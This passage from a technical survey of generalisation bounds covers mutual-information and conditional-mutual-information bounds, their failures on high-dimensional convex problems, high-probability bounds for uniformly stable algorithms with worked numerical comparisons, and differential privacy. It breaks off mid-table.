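The stronger requirement is useful for rules that add noise. Suppose a rule returns the share of heads plus normal noise with standard deviation 0.05, roughly equal to the share's sampling error. Deleting a flip shifts the centre of the output distribution slightly, and the average divergence is at most 0.005. The expected gap is then at most 0.05 for every loss between 0 and 1.

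Like Ligett and Shenfeld, Feldman and Steinke wanted to cover analysts who adapt their questions to earlier answers. Their notion of stability covers them because the values of $\varepsilon$ for successive analyses add up. It also averages over the examples, so its value depends on the variance of the data, whereas differential privacy depends on the largest possible change. They can therefore add less noise when the quantity being estimated varies little, such as the frequency of a rare event. They point out that the averaging would make it a poor definition of privacy, because a rule could expose one person completely and still count as stable.

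### The Gaussian sample mean

For continuous data, $I(S;W)$ can be infinite even when the expected generalisation gap is small. The average of $n$ normally distributed numbers is a deterministic function of the sample and takes continuous values, so $I(S;W)$ is infinite. Yet its expected gap under the squared loss is only $2\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the data.

The other examples blur the contribution of any single one. Bu and colleagues calculate

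$$I(W;Z_i)=\frac12\ln\frac{n}{n-1},$$

which is about $1/(2n)$. The squared loss has no upper limit and its spread grows with the distance of the hypothesis from the mean, so they measure the spread of the loss at a hypothesis drawn from the rule's own output distribution. The result is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{gap}\le\sigma^2\,\frac{n+1}{n}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{n}{n-1}}.$$

For 101 examples with variance 1, the bound is 0.142, while the true gap is 0.0198. The ratio between them grows with more data, since the bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ and the gap like $1/n$. *Fast Rate Information-theoretic Bounds on Generalization Errors* (Wu, Manton and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding a condition on the loss under which the bound scales with the mutual information instead of its square root.

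A rule can have infinite mutual information with its data even if it depends on them only weakly. In another of Bu and colleagues' examples, the data are random vectors in the plane, and the loss is lower the more closely the chosen direction matches the vector's. One rule returns the best direction for the sample in 5% of runs and a random direction otherwise. Its expected gap is 5% of the gap for a rule that always returns the best direction, but $I(S;W)$ is infinite for both.

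The one-example version can also give a smaller bound for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a training method that adds normal noise to every gradient step. The weights can gain information about $Z_i$ only at the steps that use $Z_i$, and the noise limits how much they gain. For one schedule of shrinking steps and $K$ passes through the data, the bound is of order $\sqrt{\ln K/n}$, compared with $\sqrt{\ln(nK)/n}$ from the whole-sample argument. Bu and colleagues concede that practitioners usually add far less noise, and with the usual amount the bound does not shrink as $n$ grows.

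### Guessing which of two examples the rule saw

Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, removed the infinities by changing the question. Draw $n$ pairs of examples, and toss a fair coin for each pair to decide which member goes into the training sample. The other member is a "ghost" that the rule never sees. Someone who knows all the pairs and the returned hypothesis now has to guess the coin tosses $U=(U_1,\dots,U_n)$. *Conditional mutual information* (CMI) measures how much the hypothesis helps:

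$$\mathrm{CMI}=I(W;U\mid\text{the pairs}),\qquad\big|\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{gap}\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{CMI}}{n}}.$$

The expected gap is the average loss on the ghosts minus the average loss on the training examples. If the hypothesis contained no information about the coins, the two averages would be equal.

Each coin has an entropy of $\ln2$, so CMI is at most $n\ln2$. It also never exceeds $I(S;W)$. If a rule's output reveals one training example, its CMI is about one bit, even if the example is a real number with infinitely many digits. If the output reveals the whole sample, CMI reaches its maximum, where the bound is 1.18 and therefore vacuous.

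In the coin example, the two flips are equal in half of all pairs, so nobody can tell which one the rule used. For the other pairs, the best guess is the flip that agrees with the prediction, which is right 54% of the time. The CMI is about 0.50 nats, lower than the plain mutual information of 0.693, but the larger constant in the formula makes the bound worse, at about 0.10.

Conditioning helps much more with a rule that learns a cut-off on a line. With continuous inputs, natural rules of this kind have infinite mutual information. Suppose the rule puts its cut-off at the largest input labelled $-1$. Its output depends on one training example, and Steinke and Zakynthinou show that a rule that depends on only $k$ of its examples has a CMI of at most $k\ln(2n)$. With 10,000 examples that is 9.9 nats, so the expected gap is at most 0.045. If the rule makes no training errors, another of their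 bounds limits the expected risk to $3\,\mathrm{CMI}/n$, or 0.003.

Researchers have since combined these ideas in many ways, for instance by conditioning on one pair at a time. *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (2026) arranges the older bounds and several new ones by tightness in a single scheme.

### Multiplying information by stability

All these bounds multiply information by a constant for the spread of the loss. Wang and Mao (2023), in *Sample-Conditioned Hypothesis Stability Sharpens Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, replace that constant with a stability parameter. Let $W^{(i)}$ be the hypothesis the rule returns when $Z_i$ is replaced, with the same seed, and let $\gamma$ be the rule's uniform stability for a shared seed. One form of their result is

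$$\big|\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{gap}\big|\le\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\sqrt{I(W;Z_i\mid W^{(i)})}.$$

The argument compares the losses at $W$ and $W^{(i)}$, which differ by at most $\gamma$, whereas the earlier proofs had to allow for the whole range of the loss.

Wang and Mao also state a stronger form with $I(W;Z_i)$ under the root, but it is false in general. Suppose $W$ is the share of heads in 101 fair coin flips and the loss is the distance between $W$ and the outcome of a flip. Then $\gamma=1/101$ and $I(W;Z_i)\approx0.005$, so the stronger form would limit the expected gap to 0.001, but the true value is $1/202$, about 0.005. The proof fails because it averages over the neighbours that $W$ could have had, and this average depends on $Z_i$ through $W$, unlike the actual neighbour $W^{(i)}$.

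The conditional form gives 0.0083 for the same rule. Uniform stability alone gives 0.0099, so the information term tightens the bound slightly. It does so only when $W$ carries less than half a nat of information about $Z_i$ given $W^{(i)}$.

### Convex problems where the bounds do not vanish

In stochastic convex optimisation, a hypothesis is a vector of bounded length, and the loss is a convex function of it with bounded slope. Stochastic gradient descent comes within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest risk after on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples, regardless of the vector's dimension $d$, but information-theoretic bounds can fail completely to show this.

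A majority vote in many dimensions illustrates this. Let each example be a list of $d$ fair coin flips, coded as $+1$ and $-1$ and divided by $\sqrt d$ so that the vector has length 1. The loss of a hypothesis $w$ on an example $z$ is $-\langle w,z\rangle$, which is low when $w$ points in a similar direction to $z$. The rule takes a majority vote in each coordinate and scales the result to length 1. With 101 examples, its expected gap is 0.0796 for every $d$. No other rule that outputs vectors of length 1 can have a much larger expected gap, because the average of the examples has an expected length of at most $1/\sqrt{101}\approx0.0995$.

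The hypothesis now contains $d$ separate votes, and its mutual information with the data grows in proportion to $d$. If we use only the loss's range, from $-1$ to $1$, the whole-sample bound is $0.117\sqrt d$ and the one-example bound is $0.0796\sqrt d$. For $d = 10{,}000$, they are 11.7 and 8.0.

CMI is bounded, but here it reaches its maximum. With 10,000 coordinates, the product $\langle w,z\rangle$ is about 0.08 for a training example and about 0 for a ghost, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in both cases. An observer can therefore almost always tell which examples were in the sample, even though the rule barely overfits in terms of loss.

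With fair flips, a rule could avoid the leak by returning $w=0$, which is as good as anything else. Livni (2023), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, closes this escape by giving the coordinates unknown biases, so that a rule has to learn which way each one leans. The loss is the squared distance between $w$ and $z$. For every rule that reaches excess risk $\varepsilon$ with $n$ examples, some choice of biases forces

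$$I(S;W)\ge\sum_{i=1}^nI(W;Z_i)\ge c\,\frac{d}{\varepsilon^5n^6},$$

where $c$ is a constant, up to logarithmic factors. At the best possible rate, $\varepsilon\approx1/\sqrt n$, the information is at least of order $d/n^{3.5}$. So when $d$ is far larger than $n^{3.5}$, both bounds exceed the true excess risk. Livni argues that noise is no remedy, because a rule with enough noise to hide the data no longer learns. The problem is otherwise an easy one, and classical arguments limit the gap to order $1/\sqrt n$ for any rule.

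Haghifam and co-authors had already found examples where information-theoretic bounds fail for gradient descent and noisy versions of it, in *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (2022). According to Wang and Mao, every bound known at the time, including CMI, fails to vanish on at least one of these examples. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues also present a case where most bounds based on KL divergence fail but uniform stability does not.

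In 2024, Attias and co-authors extended the result for CMI to every accurate rule, using the linear loss and biased coordinates. At the smallest sample size that suffices for learning, CMI is a fixed fraction of $n$, so the bound stays constant as $n$ grows. Considering one example at a time does not improve the bound's order. They also constructed an observer that, with probability at least 1/3, identifies a constant fraction of the training examples while almost never mistaking a fresh example for one of them.

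### Replies to the counterexamples

Wang and Mao attribute the failures to bounding the loss by its range. The vote in $d$ dimensions supports this explanation. For a fixed $w$, the loss is a sum of $d$ small independent terms and is $1/\sqrt d$-sub-Gaussian. Using that constant in place of the range cancels the factor $\sqrt d$, and the two bounds become 0.117 and 0.0796, the second of which matches the true gap. But this requires knowing that the coordinates are independent. Wang and Mao instead use stability to shrink the constant, and report that their bounds vanish on one of the problems from Haghifam and co-authors. In that case the bounds vanish mainly because of the stability parameter, which bounds the gap even without information theory.

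Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, keep CMI but apply it to a simpler hypothesis. They project $W$ onto a few random directions, add noise, and map the result back to $d$ dimensions. This substitute can reveal only as much as fits in the few directions. The gap of the original rule is then at most the CMI bound for the substitute plus the difference between the two gaps. For the linear loss, one random direction is enough, and the bound is

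$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{gap}\le\frac{8LR}{\sqrt n},$$

where $R$ is the maximum length of $w$ and $L$ limits the slope of the loss. It holds for every rule, every distribution on the unit ball and every $d$, and the same method covers Livni's problem.

So CMI can give the right rate after all. For this problem, though, the length of the average example limits the gap to $LR/\sqrt n$, an eighth of the new bound. With 101 examples and $L=R=1$, the new bound is 0.80.

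Sefidgaran and colleagues also conclude that good generalisation does not require memorising the data, because a version of the substitute with more directions has nearly the same gap and does not allow an observer to recognise the training data. Under the linear loss, the substitute also has the same expected risk as the original, because it equals the original on average over the random directions. The equal risk matters because even a constant rule has a small gap. The theorem of Attias and co-authors does not rule out such a substitute, because it covers only hypotheses inside the ball and the substitute is usually too long to lie inside it.

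## Worst-case sensitivity of the loss and high-probability bounds

Chebyshev's inequality turns average-case results into statements about single samples, but its bound on the gap grows like $1/\sqrt\delta$, so it is loose when $\delta$ has to be tiny. Suppose a team tries 1,000 settings of a learning rule and keeps the one with the lowest training error. To bound that setting's gap with 99% confidence, the team needs a bound that fails for at most one sample in 100,000 at each setting, because the setting it keeps may be one whose bound failed. Feldman and Vondrak (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, cite this kind of tuning as a reason to seek bounds that grow only with $\ln(1/\delta)$.

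A learning rule is uniformly stable with parameter $\gamma$ if replacing one training example never changes the loss by more than $\gamma$. Uniform stability gives high-probability bounds on the generalisation error. Losses in this section lie between 0 and $M$.

### The classical bound and its factor of $\sqrt n$

The expected gap equals the average replace-one sensitivity, so it is at most $\gamma$. To get from there to individual samples, Bousquet and Elisseeff used McDiarmid's inequality, which applies to any function $f$ of independent variables. If replacing the $j$-th variable changes $f$ by at most $c_j$, then

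$$\Pr\big[f-\mathbb{E}f\ge t\big]\le\exp\Big(-\frac{2t^2}{\sum_j c_j^2}\Big).$$

Let $f$ be the gap. Replacing one training example changes the population risk by at most $\gamma$. It also changes the loss on each of the other $n-1$ training examples by at most $\gamma$, which moves the training error by less than $\gamma$. Finally, the training error now includes the loss on the new example instead of the old one, a change of at most $M/n$. The total is at most $2\gamma+M/n$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$,

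$$\mathrm{gap}\le\gamma+\Big(2\gamma\sqrt n+\frac{M}{\sqrt n}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2}}.$$

(Bousquet and Elisseeff's own formula has $2\gamma$ and $4\gamma$ in place of $\gamma$ and $2\gamma$, because they define stability by deleting an example.)

The bound is uninformative for the majority rule, which has $\gamma=1$. A rule that predicts the share of heads in 101 flips, with the distance between prediction and outcome as the loss, has $\gamma=1/101$. For this rule, the bound puts the gap below 0.375 for 95% of samples. The actual gap is twice the squared distance of the share from 1/2, and is below 0.018 for about 95% of samples.

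The term $\gamma\sqrt n$ makes the bound weak when $\gamma$ is large. If $\gamma=1/n$, the term is of the same order as sampling error. If $\gamma=1/\sqrt n$, then $2\gamma\sqrt n=2$, and for $M=1$ the bound exceeds 1 at every confidence level above 40%, however large the sample. This matters because, according to Feldman and Vondrak's 2018 paper, two standard methods for convex problems, regularised training and gradient descent, reach their best expected loss when $\gamma$ is of order $1/\sqrt n$, since making them more stable means fitting the data less well.

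### From $\sqrt n$ to $\log n$

McDiarmid's inequality allows for the possibility that every replacement moves the gap by the full $2\gamma$. Nobody knew in 2002 whether a stable rule could really behave that badly. Feldman and Vondrak showed in 2018 that it cannot. For $M=1$, they proved that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{gap}^2\big]\le16\gamma^2+\frac2n$$

and that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

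$$\mathrm{gap}\le8\sqrt{\Big(2\gamma+\frac1n\Big)\ln\frac8\delta}.$$

The best earlier bound on the squared gap was $6\gamma+1/(2n)$. The new bound implies that a typical gap is of order $\gamma+1/\sqrt n$, with no extra factor multiplying $\gamma$.

Their proof of the tail bound involves imagining the rule run on many independent samples, then picking a run whose gap is close to the largest, using a randomised selection that depends very little on any single example. The whole procedure, including the selection, is then stable, so the expected gap of the selected run is small. Large gaps must therefore be rare, since otherwise the selected run would usually have one.

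The tail bound shrinks like $\sqrt\gamma$ when the second moment suggests $\gamma$. In 2019 Feldman and Vondrak closed most of this difference. For some constant $c$, and again for $M=1$,

$$|\mathrm{gap}|\le c\left(\gamma\,\ln n\,\ln\frac n\delta+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. They start by bounding the gap on $n$ examples through the gap on a smaller number $n'$. McDiarmid's inequality gives a bound of order $\gamma\sqrt{n'}+1/\sqrt{n'}$ there, and choosing $n'=1/\gamma$ makes it $2\sqrt\gamma$, which already recovers the 2018 rate in a few lines. To go further, they subtract the mean from the loss and cut off its rare extreme values, which shrinks its range, and then repeat both steps. The recursion has about $\log n$ levels, and these account for the factor $\ln n$.

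So a rule with $\gamma$ of order $1/\sqrt n$ has, up to logarithms, the same guarantee as a rule that ignores its data. Feldman and Vondrak call this result somewhat surprising. It settled an open problem about regularised convex learning.

Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, gave a shorter proof and improved the dependence on $\delta$, making the stability term $\gamma\ln n\ln(1/\delta)$. They also stated the remaining difficulty as a question about sums of weakly dependent random variables, and asked whether the factor $\ln n$ was necessary.

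It was not. In August 2026 Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\mathrm{gap}|\le e\left[33\,\gamma\ln\frac{e^2}{\delta}+M\sqrt{\frac2n\ln\frac{e^2}{\delta}}\,\right],$$

which is of order $\gamma\ln(1/\delta)+M\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/n}$.

### How the proof avoids the logarithm

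The proof bounds the moments of the gap, using the norm $\|X\|_p=(\mathbb{E}|X|^p)^{1/p}$. By Markov's inequality, $|X|$ exceeds $e\|X\|_p$ with probability at most $e^{-p}$, so a bound on $\|X\|_p$ with $p$ close to $\ln(1/\delta)$ gives a bound on $|X|$ that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. It is therefore enough to show that $\|X\|_p$ is of order $p\gamma+M\sqrt{p/n}$ when $X$ is the gap.

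The opening move, which Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen take from Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, replaces the gap by a sum of terms that are easier to handle. For each position $i$, let

$$g_i(S)=\mathbb{E}_{Z_i'}\big[R(A(S^{(i)}))-\ell(A(S^{(i)}),Z_i)\big].$$

The hypothesis $A(S^{(i)})$ is trained without $Z_i$, so $g_i$ has mean zero conditional on the other examples. Replacing $A(S)$ with $A(S^{(i)})$ changes each of the two losses by at most $\gamma$, so $n$ times the gap differs from $\sum_i g_i$ by at most $2\gamma n$. Replacing any other example $Z_j$ changes $g_i$ by at most $\beta=2\gamma$.

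Next, we split $g_i$ into its average over all the other examples, which depends on $Z_i$ alone, and a remainder $h_i$. The averages are independent of each other, and they are the sampling error of the rule's average loss function. Their sum has a $p$-th moment of at most $M\sqrt{2pn}$. The remainder $h_i$ has mean zero given $Z_i$, and also given all the other examples.

This double centring is why $\gamma\sqrt n$ was too pessimistic. Each $h_i$ depends on $n-1$ other examples and changing one of them changes $h_i$ by at most $2\gamma$, so $h_i$ is typically of order $\gamma\sqrt n$. If all $n$ terms had the same sign, their sum would be of order $\gamma n^{3/2}$, and dividing by $n$ would give $\gamma\sqrt n$. But doubly centred terms are nearly uncorrelated, so their sum is typically of order $\gamma n$, and dividing by $n$ gives $\gamma$. It remains to show that the tails behave as well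 as the variance does.

Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen do this first for examples that are fair random signs $\varepsilon_i=\pm1$. On this "sign cube", double centring forces the form $h_i=\varepsilon_i q_i$, where $q_i$ depends only on the other signs and has mean zero. Let $F=\sum_i h_i$. If $\mathbb{E}\,e^{t|F|}$ stays below a constant for some $t$ of order $1/(n\beta)$, then $F$ has exponential tails on the scale $n\beta$, and its $p$-th moment is at most of order $pn\beta$. The inequality

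$$e^x\le\sqrt{1+2x}\;e^{4x^2}\qquad(|x|\le\tfrac14)$$

turns $e^{tF}$ into a product of square roots times a correction that involves only $\sum_i h_i^2$. McDiarmid's inequality controls the correction. The hard part is the average of the product

$$\mathbb{E}\prod_{i=1}^n(1+\varepsilon_i a_i),\qquad a_i=2tq_i.$$

This average is the expected number of fixed points of a random map on sign vectors. Let $u_1,\dots,u_n$ be independent and uniform between $-1$ and $1$, and let the map send $x$ to the vector whose $i$-th sign is $+1$ if $u_i\le a_i(x)$ and $-1$ otherwise. The $i$-th sign of the result agrees with $x_i$ with probability $(1+x_ia_i(x))/2$. Since the $u_i$ are independent, the product of these probabilities over $i$ is the probability that the map fixes $x$, and summing over all $2^n$ vectors gives the expected number of fixed points.

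If the $a_i$ were constants, the map would send every vector to the same vector and would have exactly one fixed point. Here the $a_i$ vary a little with $x$, so the map may have more. For two vectors that differ in $s$ signs to be fixed points of the same map, each of the $s$ corresponding numbers $u_i$ has to lie between two thresholds that are at most a constant times $(s-1)/n$ apart. The probability of this is small enough to offset the number of ways to choose the $s$ signs, and the expected number of fixed points is below 6.5 for every $n$. The counting argument treats all the signs at once, whereas the earlier proofs split the sample into blocks at about $\log_2 n$ scales and added a term to the bound for each scale.

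The last step carries the estimate over to arbitrary data. Draw a second, independent copy of the sample, pair it with the first, and let a fair sign for each pair decide which member to use. The two members have the same distribution, so this changes nothing on average, but once the pairs are fixed only the signs are random and the cube estimate applies. (Conditional mutual information rests on the same pairing.) Fixing the pairs slightly spoils one of the two centring conditions, and McDiarmid's inequality bounds the damage. Altogether,

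$$\Big\|\sum_i g_i\Big\|_p\le16\,pn\beta+M\sqrt{2pn},$$

and hence

$$\|\mathrm{gap}\|_p\le33\,p\gamma+M\sqrt{\frac{2p}{n}}.$$

### Lower bounds

Neither term can be removed from the bound. The sampling term remains even for a rule that always returns the same hypothesis, which has $\gamma=0$. To see that the other term is needed, let $M=1$ and take continuous inputs with coin-flip labels. Let the loss be $1-\gamma$ if the label is tails and 0 if it is heads, plus $\gamma$ if the example was not in the training sample. Replacing one training example changes the loss at any point by at most $\gamma$, yet the expected gap is $\gamma$. *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* proved in 2020 that some stable rules have a gap of order $\gamma+M/\sqrt n$ with constant probability. The August 2026 bound therefore has the right order at a fixed confidence level.

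How the bound should depend on $\delta$ is a subtler matter. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy had a lower bound for sums of the kind that appear in the proof. A simple case of such a sum is

$$\frac\beta2\sum_{i\ne j}\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j=\frac\beta2\Big[\Big(\sum_i\varepsilon_i\Big)^2-n\Big].$$

For large $n$, the squared sum of signs behaves like $n$ times the square of a standard normal variable. That square exceeds $2\ln(1/\delta)$ with probability roughly $\delta$, and the whole expression then reaches about $\beta n\ln(1/\delta)$. The factor $\ln(1/\delta)$ therefore cannot be reduced to its square root.

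That does not yet settle the question for learning rules with bounded losses. One can try to build such a rule from coin flips. Let $T$ be the sum of the training signs, and let the loss on a flip $\varepsilon$ be $M/2-\gamma\varepsilon T/2$. The rule is $\gamma$-stable, and its gap, $\gamma T^2/(2n)$, has the desired tail. But the loss must stay between 0 and $M$, so $\gamma|T|/2$ is at most $M/2$ and the gap is at most $M|T|/(2n)$, which is no more than the sampling error of a fixed hypothesis.

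*Algorithmic Stability I*, published by the same two authors in November 2026, avoids the cap by using a much larger learning problem. Each example has a number of yes-or-no features that is exponential in $n$. Each feature is present half the time, and any two are independent. With so many features, there is a chance of a few per cent that one of them appears in more than three quarters of the training examples. The rule looks for such a feature and lowers the loss on examples that have it, by $\gamma/2$ for every occurrence above the threshold, up to a limit of $M/8$. At least three quarters of the sample has the feature but only half of the population does, so at least a quarter of the reduction is added to the gap. Each further occurrence above the threshold lowers the probability by at most a factor of about 8. An excess of order $\ln(1/\delta)$ therefore occurs with probability at least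 $\delta$ and produces a gap of order $\gamma\ln(1/\delta)$.

Together with a matching upper bound, this determines the worst case. For every $n\ge1$, $p\ge1$, $M>0$ and $\gamma\ge0$, the largest $p$-th moment of the gap over all data distributions, losses and deterministic $\gamma$-stable rules satisfies

$$\sup\|\mathrm{gap}\|_p\asymp\min\Big\{M,\;\gamma p+M\sqrt{\frac pn}\Big\},$$

where $\asymp$ means equality up to constant factors. One learning problem attains the lower bound for all $p$ at once. No bound that uses only $\gamma$, $M$, $n$ and $\delta$ can have a better order.

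A bound that uses more information still can. The extreme rule searches exponentially many features for a coincidence, with no limit on computing time, and ordinary rules may have much lighter tails. *Algorithmic Stability I* itself gives a version that adapts to the hypothesis. If $V$ is the variance of the trained hypothesis's loss on a fresh example, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

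$$|\mathrm{gap}|\le84\,\gamma\ln\frac{e^2}\delta+2\sqrt{\frac{V}{n}\ln\frac{e^2}\delta}+\frac{4M}{n}\ln\frac{e^2}\delta.$$

The variance is at most $R(M-R)$, where $R$ is the population risk, so the sampling term is small when $R$ is close to zero. When both $\gamma$ and $R$ are of order $1/n$, the bound is also of order $1/n$ at a fixed confidence level.

### The bounds in numbers

A bound of optimal order can still be too large to be useful. The table gives the bounds for 10,000 examples, a loss between 0 and 1, and $\delta=0.01$. Each entry is an upper limit on the gap that holds for at least 99% of samples. For comparison, Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.015 for a hypothesis chosen in advance.

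| Bound | Stability term, up to constants | $\gamma=1/n$ | $\gamma=1/\sqrt n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDiarmid's inequality (2002) | $\gamma\sqrt{n\ln(1/\delta)}$ | 0.046 | 3.1 |
| Square-root bound (2018) | $\sqrt{\gamma\ln(1/\delta)}$ | 0.36 | 2.9 |
| Second moment with Chebyshev's inequality (2018) | $\gamma/\sqrt\delta$ | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| Moment bound with one factor $\log n$ (2019) | $\gamma\ln n\ln(1/\delta)$ | 1.1 | 86 |
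| August 2026 | $\gamma\ln(1/\delta)$ | 0.16 | 6.0 |
| November 2026, with $V\le1/4$ | $\gamma\ln(1/\delta)$ | 0.084 | 5.6 |

The 2019 row gives the moment bound of Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, converted into a tail bound in the same way as in the August 2026 paper. The table omits Feldman and Vondrak's 2019 bound because its constant $c$ is unspecified.

For $\gamma=1/n$, the oldest method gives the smallest bound. For $\gamma=1/\sqrt n$, the August 2026 bound improves on its 2019 predecessor by a factor of fourteen, from 86 to 6.0, but both are useless for a gap that cannot exceed 1. At this confidence level, the new bound's stability term is about $593\gamma$, against $3\gamma\sqrt n$ from McDiarmid's inequality, so the new term is smaller only with more than 38,000 examples. For a rule with $\gamma=1/\sqrt n$, the new bound drops below 1 at about 363,000 examples and below 0.1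 at about 36 million. The new result is a real advance for such a rule because McDiarmid's inequality never gives a bound below 1.

The constant is larger than necessary. For $\delta\le e^{-2}$, we can use the moment $p=\ln(1/\delta)$ instead of $\ln(e^2/\delta)$, which lowers the August figures from 0.16 to 0.12 and from 6.0 to 4.2. The general theory leaves far more room for improvement, because the constants in the upper and lower bounds on the worst moment differ by a factor of more than 21,000.

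The only entry below 1 in the last column comes from combining the 2018 second-moment bound with the crude inequality that the later work was meant to replace. This bound has a worse dependence on $\delta$, but its constants are small. With $\gamma=1/\sqrt n$, the August 2026 bound is smaller only when $\delta$ is below about 1 in 80,000, whatever the sample size. The team with 1,000 settings needs $\delta$ of 1 in 100,000 for each, which is just below that threshold, but it would still need millions of examples for either bound to be useful.

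When $n=10{,}000$ and $\gamma=0.01$, the rule that adds $\gamma$ to the loss on unseen examples has a gap above 0.021 on about 1% of samples. So the worst-case gap of a stable rule in this setting, at 99% confidence, is between 0.021 and 0.42. The 2026 theorems establish how this worst-case gap scales but do not narrow the range.

### Random rules

These bounds assume a deterministic rule. For a random rule, Feldman and Vondrak suggest applying them to the loss averaged over the rule's randomness, but the bounds then cover only the average gap over seeds. This average can be small even when the gap is large in each run. For example, Alabdulmohsin's coin-tossing rule has $\gamma=0$ for the averaged loss, but a gap of $+1/2$ or $-1/2$ on every run.

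*Algorithmic Stability I* rules out this kind of cancellation with a stricter condition. The two runs share a seed $r$, and the root mean square of the change in loss has to be small at every test point:

$$\sup_{S,\,i,\,z_i',\,z}\Big(\mathbb{E}_r\big|\ell(A(S;r),z)-\ell(A(S^{(i)};r),z)\big|^2\Big)^{1/2}\le\gamma.$$

The coin-tossing rule fails this test with $\gamma\approx0.71$, because removing an example from the sample changes the loss on that example in half of all runs. Under the stricter condition, for all but a fraction $\delta$ of samples, the November 2026 bound holds for the root mean square of the gap over seeds, with $V$ averaged over seeds. Large gaps are still possible, but only for a few seeds.

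### Excess risk for strongly convex losses

A bound on the gap must include the sampling term of order $1/\sqrt n$, but a bound on excess risk need not, because a sample that happens to be easy lowers the training error of all hypotheses together and hardly affects which one the rule selects.

The standard example is a loss that is $G$-Lipschitz and *$\lambda$-strongly convex*, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as $\frac\lambda2\|w\|^2$. Minimising the training error of such a loss has uniform stability of at most $4G^2/(\lambda n)$. For a rule that minimises training error, the expected excess risk is at most the expected gap, so it is at most $4G^2/(\lambda n)$ too. Shalev-Shwartz and co-authors obtained this rate in 2009, and their work left open whether it also holds with high probability at a cost of only $\ln(1/\delta)$. In 2021 Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy came within a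 factor $\log n$. *Algorithmic Stability I* removes that factor: with probability at least $1-\delta$, the minimiser $\hat w$ of the training error satisfies

$$R(\hat w)-\inf_wR(w)\le\frac{1310\,G^2}{\lambda n}\ln\frac{e^2}\delta.$$

The bound does not depend on the dimension, and the loss does not have to be smooth.

The proof studies the lowest attainable training error as a function of the sample. Replacing one example changes this minimum by $1/n$ times the difference between the losses of $\hat w$ on the new and old examples, with an error of at most $8G^2/(\lambda n^2)$. Averaging over the new example and summing over all positions therefore recovers the gap of $\hat w$ to within $8G^2/(\lambda n)$. Combining this with the minimum gives the population risk, and the parts that depend on single examples cancel, which removes the $1/\sqrt n$ term. Only interactions between examples remain.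 These are small, because the effect of replacing two examples together differs from the sum of the separate effects by at most $16G^2/(\lambda n^2)$. The same concentration theorem for doubly centred sums then bounds their total.

In practice, algorithms usually minimise the training error only approximately. If the training error ends up $\Delta$ above its minimum, the excess risk bound grows by $G\sqrt{2\Delta/\lambda}$, so $\Delta$ has to be of order $1/n^2$ to keep the rate. The subgradient method that the paper analyses takes on the order of $n^2$ steps to reach this accuracy.

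The constant matters here as well. With $G=\lambda=1$, 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.01$, the new bound on the excess risk is 0.87, when these assumptions already limit it to 2. Excess risk is never negative, so Markov's inequality can be applied directly to its expected value, which gives a bound of 0.04. The new bound is smaller than this one only when $\delta$ is below about 1 in 3,300.

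## Worst-case sensitivity of the output distribution and differential privacy

Uniform stability limits the change in one particular loss, and it may no longer hold if the output is rounded or the loss is replaced. TV-, KL- and max-KL-stability limit the change in the distribution of the rule's whole output, for every pair of neighbouring samples. Such a limit applies to every bounded loss and still holds after any further processing of the output. When several analyses use the same data, their limits can be combined to bound the total change. A rule whose output depends on its data must be random to satisfy such a limit.

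### From neighbouring samples to the expected gap

Let the loss lie between 0 and 1 and let the rule be $\varepsilon$-TV-stable. The expected gap is the average over positions $i$ of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A(S^{(i)}),Z_i)-\ell(A(S),Z_i)\big].$$

With the sample and the replacement fixed, the two losses, averaged over the rule's randomness, differ by at most the total variation distance between $A(S^{(i)})$ and $A(S)$, which is at most $\varepsilon$. Hence $|\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{gap}|\le\varepsilon$, whatever the loss.

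Max-KL-stability, better known as differential privacy, gives a similar bound. Let an event have probability $p$ under $A(S)$ and $q$ under $A(S')$. The definition, applied to the event and to its complement, gives

$$p\le e^{\varepsilon}q+\delta,\qquad 1-q\le e^{\varepsilon}(1-p)+\delta.$$

Adding the two inequalities and rearranging yields

$$p-q\le\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1+2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}.$$

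The right-hand side therefore bounds the total variation distance, and hence also the variational information $J$ and the expected gap. Bassily and colleagues directly prove a slightly looser bound of $e^\varepsilon-1+\delta$ on the expected gap.

Alabdulmohsin states that $J\le(e^\varepsilon-1+\delta)/2$. This bound is correct for $\delta=0$ but not in general. For example, if the data are continuous and a rule publishes each training example independently with probability $\delta$, the rule is differentially private with $\varepsilon=0$. The bound would then be $\delta/2$, but $J=\delta$.

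### The majority rule with noise

The usual way to make a count private is to add Laplace noise, whose density at $x$ is $\frac\varepsilon2e^{-\varepsilon|x|}$. Replacing one flip changes the number of heads by at most 1, which changes the density of the noisy count at any point by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$. The noisy count is therefore private with $\delta=0$. Predicting heads whenever the noisy count exceeds 50.5 is also private, because post-processing preserves privacy.

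When $\varepsilon=0.1$, the noise has an average size of 10, while the count of heads in 101 fair flips has a standard deviation of 5. The table compares several bounds on the expected gap with its true value.

| Basis | Expected gap at most |
|---|---|
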